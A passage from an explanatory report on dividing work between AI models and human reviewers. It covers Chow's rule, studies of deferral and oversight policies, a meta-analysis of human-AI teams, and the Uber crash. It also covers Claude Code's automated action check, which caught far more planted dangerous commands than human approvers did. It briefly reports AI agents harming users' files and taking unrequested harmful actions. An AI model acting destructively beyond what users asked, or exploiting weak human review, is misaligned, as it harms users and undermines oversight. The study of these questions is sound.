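But a high standard can also harm people, and that harm is harder to see. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against a similar reference standard. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. If half of 100 people with retinopathy attend and doctors detect 73% of the cases among them, about 63 of the 100 go undetected. If the FDA had refused IDx-DR until it reached 95% sensitivity, many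 of those people would have remained undiagnosed. These figures come from separate studies, so they don't prove that IDx-DR outperforms doctors, but they show that existing care missed many cases.

Standards borrowed from another field can be just as misleading. If a regulator had required 85% sensitivity in MASAI, the target the FDA set for IDx-DR, AI-supported screening would have failed at 80.5%. The regulator would then have kept standard reading by two radiologists, even though its sensitivity was only 73.8%.

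The fairer comparison is with the care people would actually get without the system, whether that is two radiologists, one tired doctor or nobody. The standard can still be careful people rather than average ones, as in Waymo's collision-avoidance tests. The standard also needs a separate limit on the worst outcomes, because one fault can spread to every site. Requiring a higher average would not remove that risk, because a system that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about every patient photographed with a particular camera.

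## Dividing cases between the model and people

An organisation can let the model decide the cases it is likely to get right and give the rest to people. The MASAI trial similarly used a risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. A model that makes too many errors to decide every case alone may still be accurate enough to decide a large share of them, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

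### Chow's rule

Suppose the model has a probability p of being wrong about a particular case, and an error costs L. Letting the model decide then costs pL on average. Let d be the full cost of giving the case to a person, including the person's time and mistakes. Handing the case over is cheaper when

pL > d, which means p > d/L.

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. In the worked example on costs, an error cost $500 and a person working from scratch cost $30 a case, so the threshold is 30/500, or 6%. The model should decide any case where its chance of error is below 6%, and a person should decide the rest.

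How much this saves depends on whether the errors cluster in cases the model finds doubtful. The model in the worked example made 40 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose they fall like this:

| Cases (illustrative) | Model's chance of error | Expected errors | Cost per case if the model decides | Cost per case if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1% | 8 | **$5** | $30 |
| 150 | 8% | 12 | $40 | **$30** |
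| 50 | 40% | 20 | $200 | **$30** |

Following the rule costs (800 × $5 + 200 × $30) / 1,000 = $10.00 per case. The cheapest single option for all cases was human review, at $16.40 per case. But if every case had the same 4% chance of error, no cases would go to people under the rule, and the cost would stay at $20.00 per case.

The organisation can also use all three options at once. In the worked example, running the model alone was cheapest below an error rate of about 2.8%, human review was cheapest from there to about 10.9%, and having people work from scratch was cheapest above that. The same limits apply to a single case if reviewers perform equally well on every kind of case. Reviewing the 150 middle cases would cost $24.30 each instead of $30, which lowers the average to about $9.15.

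Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. In the table, the model has 80% coverage if it hands 200 cases to people, and it errs in 1% of those it keeps. If it hands over only the 50 hardest, its coverage rises to 95% and its error rate on the rest rises to 2.1%. Selective prediction is the study of systems that answer some cases and decline the rest, including this trade-off between coverage and error rate.

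Chow's formula needs a calibrated chance of error, but an organisation can set a useful threshold without one. If answers given 99% confidence are right only 95% of the time, testers can discover this and move the threshold. Moving it won't help if the model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, because no threshold will separate them.

### Allowing for where people err

The calculation above gives every handed-over case the same $30 cost, although people find some cases harder than others. Let q be the person's chance of error on a case and h the cost of the person's time. Handing over is then cheaper when pL > h + qL, which means

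p − q > h/L.

If having a person decide a case costs $15 (h) and an error costs $500 (L), a person should take the case only if the model's chance of error is more than three percentage points higher than the person's.

A model that reads contracts might have a 10% chance of error on each of two documents. One is a smudged scan that a clerk would misread 2% of the time. The clerk's error rate is eight points lower, so the clerk should read it. The other contains a clause so ambiguous that clerks get it wrong 12% of the time. The model should read that one, even though its chance of error is the same on both.

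In learning to defer, developers train a system to decide which cases the model handles and which go to a person. Each training case needs the correct answer and some record of how people did on it, so people have to work through many cases of the kind that the finished system will leave to the model. The organisation may also need new data when its staff or the model changes.

### Measuring how people use the AI's view

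A person who takes over a case may also see the AI's assessment of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) presents a method for deciding which cases to automate and what to show people about the others. The method applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. V(x) is the accuracy of people who see that probability and then make their own decision. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when x is below 50%, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, x or 1 − x. The AI should therefore decide when

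max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

In a hypothetical case, an AI gives a claim about the year a bridge opened a 92% chance of being true. If people who see that estimate judge 86% of such claims correctly, the AI should decide, because it would judge 92% of them correctly. A person should decide on a claim about a football club's record if the AI gives it a 55% chance and people who see that estimate judge 63% of such claims correctly.

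People who see the AI's probability could always match its accuracy by copying its answer. When V(x) is lower than the AI's accuracy, they must be overriding correct answers too often. The rule counts only accuracy, so an organisation that pays for people's time should also require that the gain in accuracy cover that expense. If people's time costs $15 a case and an error costs $500, people would need to be at least three percentage points more accurate than the AI.

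The researchers measured V(x) in an online experiment with 1,501 US adults, who each judged 30 factual statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw the AI's probability for each statement and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of a further $20. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its scores.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. But how they compared with the AI varied widely between cases. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI.

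The researchers used these results to predict how accurate five policies would be. They then tested the policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements, eight under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI below 33% and above 69%, people in between | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI below 39% and above 68%, people in between | Only that 57% of these statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
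| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The two largest misses, 1.6 and 1.2 points, were bigger than chance would usually produce. When the researchers instead estimated V(x) from the second group of participants, the largest miss was 2.0 points. These are small errors for a method that needs data from only one policy to predict the others.

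When people decided every statement, showing them the AI's view raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its view on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its view gave people little information. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. With automated statements counted as zero seconds, the average fell to 20 seconds under the best policy that showed the AI's view and 16 seconds under the best policy that hid it. The policy that hid it was faster mainly because it automated more statements.

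Involving people still made the best policy 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but it took 20 seconds of human time per statement. If that time costs $120 an hour, or about 67 cents per statement, including people is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $42.

A more elaborate combination would have gained little. The researchers calculated that a computer given both the AI's probability and the answer of a person who had seen that probability could reach 75.3% accuracy, compared with 74.9% from simply dividing the cases.

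Participants relied too little on the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people decided everything, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added 0.1. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, however, radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. An organisation should therefore measure V(x) with the people who will do the work.

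People may also have helped in this experiment partly because they had web access, which the AI lacked. They might add less to an AI that could search for itself. The participants were members of the public judging statements about neutral subjects, and every error counted as equally serious, so the cut-offs of 33% and 69% can't be assumed to suit medical or legal work.

### Choosing an oversight policy and testing it

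An oversight policy is the rule that says which outputs take effect directly and which go to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe a procedure called READY for choosing such a policy and checking that it meets a target. It has four steps:

1. Define what counts as success on a case, and set a target for how often the agent and its reviewers together must achieve it.
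2. Run the agent on one set of cases and find the cheapest policy that meets the target there.
3. Freeze the policy, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing later results.
4. Apply the frozen policy to held-out cases. It passes only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate, and not just the estimate, reaches the target.

The researchers tried this on 16 AI systems that audited patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system had to find the relevant blood tests, apply a clinical standard and answer "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous". It also stated its confidence as a percentage. A system succeeded if its answer matched the reference answer.

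The policy accepted any verdict at or above a confidence threshold and sent the others to a clinician. The combined success rate is therefore

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy).

Instead of having clinicians review the cases in this test, the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received.

The researchers used half of the 750 cases to choose the threshold and held out the other half. The target was 76%, but they required an estimate of 81% on the first half, because a threshold that only just passes on the cases used to choose it will often fail on new ones. In tests over a range of targets, with this five-point margin, 95% of the chosen policies passed on held-out cases, compared with only 46% without it.

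Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review. The counts of correct verdicts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone, first half of cases | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Held-out cases sent for review | 111 of 375 (29.6%) | 147 of 375 (39.2%) |
| Correct verdicts among those accepted | 221 of 264 (84%) | 178 of 228 (78%) |
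| Combined success rate (estimate) | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC was 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude's errors were more often among its low-confidence verdicts, so it could decide more cases without human review and still be right about more of them.

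The size of the gap depends on the assumption about reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values:

| Assumed accuracy of reviewers | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 | 41.6% | 29.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Review needed, GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 49.9% | 39.2% | 29.3% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs far more review than the other system. An organisation that compared the systems without measuring its own reviewers' accuracy could pay too much for a difference that hardly affects it, or overlook a difference that matters.

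The thresholds also move in jumps because many systems use only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it could meet the development target only by sending every case to a person. Some of the gap between systems at any one target therefore comes from where their confidence levels happen to fall.

The GLM-5.2 policy looked excellent but failed the held-out test. It needed review on only 10.9% of cases, and its estimated success rate of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%, which was below it. Better reviewers could not have made up the difference because they would have seen too few cases.

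A target of 76% is low for much clinical work, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, partly because of the method. With the five-point margin, the policy has to reach 90% accuracy on the first half of the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers are also 90% accurate, so the policy can leave few cases to the AI alone. All the authors work at Scale AI, which sells evaluation services and so benefits if companies decide they need such tests. The conclusion that accuracy alone is a poor guide to the cost of review doesn't depend on this financial interest, but it is based on one type of task and on reviewers who were never tested.

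### Dividing cases by type

People can also decide in advance which types of case to give the model. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy that sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a clinician, however confident the agent was, and used the confidence threshold only for "yes" and "no". They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but across all their systems and targets it sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the policy based on confidence alone. Some of that difference may again come from the jumps between thresholds, but the rule based on verdict type was at least competitive.

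In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 online workers to write such rules for a model that detects toxic comments. The workers searched for a keyword, looked at how the model handled comments containing it, and decided whether to trust the model on those comments. A larger share of the comments the model flagged were toxic when it was used with these rules than when it worked alone. When the model had been trained on comments from the same source, combining it with the rules also worked better than using keyword rules with no model.

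People can hand over only the types of case they can recognise. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) analyse this mathematically in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. A driver who can't tell whether there is a hidden driveway ahead has to make the same choice about letting the car drive itself either way. The paper concludes that the model that is most accurate when working alone may not be the best one to share work with. If nobody lets an AI agent book business trips, for example, its designer can make it better at booking personal trips even if that makes it worse at booking business ones.

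### When the model's confidence is wrong

All these methods depend on the model making errors on the same kinds of cases as it did in testing. Suppose a clinic buys a new camera, and the model reports a 2% chance of error on images where the true chance is now 12%. Chow's rule leaves those images with the model at an expected cost of $60 each, twice the cost of a person. Since no person sees these images, the problem may continue for months.

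In the study by Lai and colleagues, distribution shift also weakened the workers' rules for where to trust the model. When the model had been trained on comments from a different source, the rules still improved its results, but the combination did no better than keyword rules without any model. The model had become too poor to be much use on any kind of comment.

Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can recalibrate a model if its cases change slowly. This requires recent cases with known answers, including some that the model decided alone. An organisation can get answers for those by auditing a random sample. A sudden change will still do harm before anyone has enough new data to correct for it.

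Even without any shift, a model makes some errors with high confidence, so they never reach a person. In the audit test, 43 of the 264 verdicts that the policy accepted from Claude Sonnet 5 were wrong, as were 50 of the 228 from GPT-5.4. Raising the threshold would catch some of these errors, but reviewers would also have to read many more correct verdicts.

On the hardest verdicts, the systems' confidence fell far less than their accuracy. Across all 16 systems, "yes" verdicts were right 86% of the time and had an average confidence of 89%. "Medically ambiguous" verdicts were right only 34% of the time, yet their average confidence was 80%. If such errors would do serious harm, the organisation should add a rule for that type of verdict rather than rely on the confidence score to find them.

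### Harder cases for the people who remain

When the model takes the easy cases, people are left with a harder mix, and their average accuracy on all cases will overstate how well they do on the ones they get. In the fact-checking experiment, people without AI help correctly judged 68.9% of all statements but only about 64% of those in the uncertain middle range.

In the example of 1,000 cases, a person errs 3% of the time on average, but suppose the rate is 12% on the 200 cases that the model hands over and 0.75% on the 800 easy ones. Each handed-over case then costs $15 + 0.12 × $500 = $75 instead of $30. This raises the average cost of dividing the cases from $10.00 to $19.00, only a dollar less than running the model alone.

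The organisation can recover much of the saving by changing the threshold. At $75 a case, under Chow's rule, the model hands over only cases where its chance of error is above 15%. It would keep the 150 cases with an 8% chance of error and pass on only the 50 hardest, for an average cost of $13.75. But the organisation can find the right threshold only if it has measured how well people do on the cases they will actually receive.

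The same problem affects the audit results, which assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time on the cases the agents found most doubtful. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that reviewers would have to be right on at least 67.7% of these cases for Claude Sonnet 5's policy to meet the 76% target, and on at least 80.5% for GPT-5.4's. If reviewers were right on only 70%, only Claude's policy would meet the target.

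### Why calibration is not enough

Following whichever of the model and the person is surer can be less accurate than relying on either alone, even when each one's confidence matches how often it is right. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a more general result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer will, in some situation, be less accurate than the worst party alone, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

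An invented set of 150 cases shows how this can happen:

| Cases | Model's probability of "yes" | Person's probability of "yes" | Correct answer | Answer of the surer party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | Yes | No |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 70 | 30% | 30% | No | No |
| 20 | 60% | 60% | No | Yes |

The model is perfectly calibrated. It assigns a 60% chance of "yes" to 50 cases, of which 30 are "yes", and a 30% chance to 100 cases, of which 30 are "yes". The same is true of the person. Each alone would be right in 100 of the 150 cases. But following whichever is more confident in each case gives the right answer in only 70, because 30% is further from 50% than 60% is. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 70.

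Someone with records of both parties' answers would notice that the correct answer is "yes" whenever they disagree and "no" whenever they agree, a rule that gets all 150 cases right. Calibration measures how reliable each party is on average, not how reliable it is when the other disagrees.

The theorem has one exception. If a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, following it is always safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. Being 95% sure is not enough to justify an override, because a party that is 95% sure overall may be right much less often in the cases where the two disagree.

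The theorem shows only that such a situation is possible, not that it is common. It also covers only accuracy, so a division of work that loses a little accuracy might still be worthwhile if it saves much staff time. In practice, the organisation needs data on how the model and its people perform on the same cases. The fact-checking method has such data, because V(x) measures how accurate people are at each level of the AI's confidence. If V(x) stays as measured, choosing the more accurate option at each level will be at least as accurate overall as using only the AI or only people who see its view. The audit test has no such data about its reviewers, so an organisation copying its policy would first have to replace the assumed 90% with a measurement.

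## Measuring what human reviewers add

Sending doubtful cases to people helps only if those people correct enough of the system's errors. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two alone, although many organisations assume the combination will do better than either.

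### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To combine results from different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A negative g means the combination did worse.

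| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

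The top two rows show why so many managers believe combining staff with AI works. Staff who use an AI system usually do better than staff who don't, so a trial that compares only those two groups will usually look like a success, even if the AI alone would have done better than either.

An organisation would rarely consider letting a system run alone unless the system was at least as accurate as its staff, so the bottom row matters most for that decision. In that row's experiments, human involvement lowered performance by about half a standard deviation.

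Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People therefore introduced four more errors than they corrected in every 100 cases. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

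These averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and most of the experiments took place outside real workplaces, with models that are now old. The experiments also measured average performance, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy slightly but stops one disaster would count as a loss. But the general finding has held up in newer work. For example, people in the fact-checking experiment who saw the AI's probability did about as well as if they had copied it.

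### Why reviewers miss errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as signal detection. The reviewer looks for signs that an output is wrong and steps in when the evidence seems strong enough. This can fail because the signs are hidden or because the reviewer misses or misreads them.

Signal detection theory shows why rare errors are hard to catch, even for a careful reviewer. Suppose the reviewer feels some level of suspicion about each output. The levels for correct outputs follow a bell curve, and those for wrong outputs follow another, centred two standard deviations higher. If a fraction e of outputs are wrong, a reviewer minimizing mistakes should change an output only when the level of suspicion it raises is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one.

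| Share of outputs that are wrong | Evidence needed to change one | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 4% | 24 to 1 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. When errors are rare, most suspicious-looking outputs are correct, so it makes sense to let them through. The calculation assumes that a missed error and a wrong override are equally bad. If a missed error is ten times as bad, the evidence needed at a 4% error rate falls to 2.4 to 1, the catch rate rises to 71% and the wrong-override rate rises to 7.5%. Reviewers can weigh the two mistakes this way only if someone has told them how bad each one is.

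Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also weakens human review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the bias affected experts as well as novices and that training and instruction did little to remove it. It also cites an experiment in which people who used an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

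Fatigue and time pressure reduce the attention each case gets. Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the request showed only a command, not what it would do to the files. All the reports describe failures, so they can't show how often review worked.

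A reviewer may also depend on the system for information, as Utah's physicians did. And the cases that are hard for the system are often hard for the reviewer too. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software faults. If b is the system's chance of error on a case and t is the reviewer's chance of missing that error, the share of outputs that are wrong and get through is

average b × average t + covariance of b and t.

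The covariance is positive when the system is more likely to err on the same cases where the reviewer is more likely to miss an error. Suppose 10% of cases are hard. The system errs on 31% of hard cases and 1% of easy ones, or 4% overall. The reviewer would miss 85% of errors in hard cases and 35% in easy ones, or 40% on average across all cases. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.6% as the share of outputs that are wrong and get through, but the true share is 0.1 × 0.31 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.35, or about 2.95%. The reviewer would catch 60% of errors if they were spread evenly across cases, but catches only about 26% of the errors the system actually makes.

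### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and had street lighting. The automated system was driving, and the operator in the driver's seat had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes.

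The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, but it kept reclassifying her and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see her in time, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

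The design of the operator's job made inattention especially dangerous because the car kept driving unless the operator intervened. Looking away therefore had the same effect as approving. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. But nineteen minutes is not long, and the operator chose to watch a video rather than losing focus by accident, so an employer can't rely on short shifts alone to keep operators attentive.

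The crash shows what can happen when a company relies on a person as its safeguard without checking that the person is paying attention. One crash can't show how often operators stop watching, or whether a second operator would have prevented it. Uber later changed the software and told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

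### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, lets the company's models write and run software. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions such as running a command. In auto mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared human reviewers with an automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated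 check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from those:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows what people would add if they reviewed the commands that the check let through. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped 6 of those, or 5% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%). They stopped 15% of the commands that the check also caught, so they did worse on the commands where their review could make a difference. Together, people and the check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

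People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the people who answered that many prompts may have approved things quickly from the start. Both rates are far below the 42% at which review broke even in the worked example on costs.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced the results and said it would make auto mode the default for new sessions on three subscription plans from 14 August. It extended the change to most of its Claude apps in October. By 12 November, interactive sessions in Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), except under a configuration for US health-privacy rules, which still started with manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review the model's actions themselves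 before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on).

The experiment's strengths are that it was large, each tester encountered a known error, and the check was given the same commands as the testers. But Anthropic was testing its own product and gains if customers let it run longer without interruption. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where losing a file wouldn't matter to them. A developer whose own project was at risk might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, so readers have its catch rate but not its wrong-override rate.

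Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged. If it flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes.

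*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the automated check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported from ordinary use. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a commentary on the announcement, the programmer Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval. He notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists attack.

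The comparison is still strong evidence against relying on people to approve a long stream of routine commands. It is much weaker evidence about personal review of high-stakes changes, which Anthropic recommends, because the experiment did not test people on a few important decisions with time to think. In Anthropic's usage figures, users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They seem to engage more with plans, although many of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plans.

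### When AI alone beats an assisted person

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why assistance sometimes fails. It shows that the benefit of giving a person an AI's recommendation is the value of the new information it contains, minus a penalty for using the recommendation badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person would have done better without the AI.

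How much new information the AI gives a person depends on overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The penalty in the paper's model comes from correlation neglect, which means treating the AI's view as independent evidence when it partly repeats evidence the person already has.

In one of their examples, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor and so always agrees, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent second opinion would believe it was 83%.

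The full model concerns estimating a number, where the loss is the square of the error. It describes each source of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher precision means a better source. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence, τ_A that of the AI's evidence and λ the overlap. The expected losses are:

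- Person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- Assisted person: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 2λτ_A/T² is the cost of overlap. It disappears if λ is zero, because treating the two sources as independent is then correct. Setting the losses equal gives the points at which the best choice changes. With τ₀ and τ_H both equal to 1, they are:

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | AI alone is best |
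|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | AI precision below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 60% | AI precision below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 80% | AI precision below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

At 25% overlap, the AI should work alone only if it is more than two and a half times as precise as the person. At 80%, it only has to be more precise than the person, and assistance is never the best choice. An assisted person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, so the only reason to leave people out is that they misuse the AI's assessment.

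The model fits the pattern in the meta-analysis, where involving people reduced performance mainly when the AI performed better than they did. A reviewer who examines the patient or telephones the supplier has less overlap with the system than one who reads the same file, so seeking different evidence may do more good than reading the same evidence again. But the model covers only one kind of bias and leaves out the cost of people's time. Amin and colleagues have not yet measured overlap in real workplaces, so an organisation can't take its thresholds from the table.

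### Testing reviewers before relying on them

An organisation can directly measure most of what human reviewers add. Ghanem proposes several indicators of effective oversight, including the catch rate on planted errors, the override rate, the review time and a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the system's answer. His paper reports no new data, but each indicator measures something the others don't.

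**Planted errors.** The tester mixes cases with known errors into reviewers' ordinary work, makes sure that none of the errors can take effect, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from 36% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether they beat a break-even rate of 42%. If they catch 30 of 50, the interval is 45% to 74%, which puts them above the break-even rate.

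The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. In the signal-detection example, the same reviewer caught 84% of errors when half the outputs were wrong but only 28% when 4% were wrong, so a test with too many errors will overestimate the share that reviewers catch in normal work. At one planted error per 100 cases, a test with 50 planted errors requires 5,000 cases. The tester should also spread the errors across the working day, since an average can hide a decline like the one in Claude Code.

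Invented errors may be easier to spot than the system's own. Ghanem suggests checking this by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the system's errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of invented errors, but a later audit by specialists shows that they missed 60% of the system's own. The ratio is 1.5, and the cost formula should use the 40% catch rate for the system's errors instead of the 60% rate for invented ones. In the worked example, that difference makes running alone cheaper than review. Real errors from earlier audits therefore make the best test cases.

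**Judgement before the AI's answer.** Reviewers record their own answer, then see the system's, then make a final decision. Suppose the system is wrong in 40 cases. Reviewers were right in 30 of them at first, but kept the right answer in only 18 after seeing the system's. They caught 45% of the errors, although their first answers were right in 75% of these cases. More training in the task would do little about the 12 cases where they abandoned a right answer. If they had been right in only 18 cases at first, training or better information would be the first thing to try. Because reviewers do the whole task themselves, this method loses much of the time the system was meant to save, so it is often more practical on a sample of cases.

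**Override rates.** The share of outputs that reviewers change is cheap to record but means little without the system's error rate. With error rate e, catch rate k and wrong-override rate s, the expected override rate is

ek + (1 − e)s.

If the system errs in 4% of cases and reviewers change only 0.4% of outputs, they catch at most a tenth of the errors, even if every change is right. A low override rate can therefore be enough to prove that review is weak. Reviewers who changed 4% of outputs could still be missing errors, because they might be changing the wrong outputs. The 3% rejection rate in Claude Code likewise isn't enough to judge how well users review actions, unless we also know how many of those actions were dangerous.

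**Time per case.** A reviewer who approves a ten-page contract in five seconds has not read it. Testers can compare the median review time with the time a competent person needs, and check whether it falls as the queue grows. A long review is weaker evidence of how carefully the case was checked, since the reviewer may have been distracted or studied the wrong page. Testers can also compare the share of planted errors that quick and slow reviewers catch, to see whether extra time helps.

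Planting errors to test reviewers may also keep them alert, because people pay more attention when a system's reliability varies, according to Ghanem. If an organisation plants errors during a trial and then stops, the catch rate may fall afterwards.

### Designs that raise the catch rate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps people review AI agents. An action can look harmless on its own but still break a rule the user set, because of what the agent did earlier. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to decide whether to approve 12 proposed actions, six of them unsafe. The rates below are the share of unsafe actions they refused and the share of safe actions they refused by mistake.

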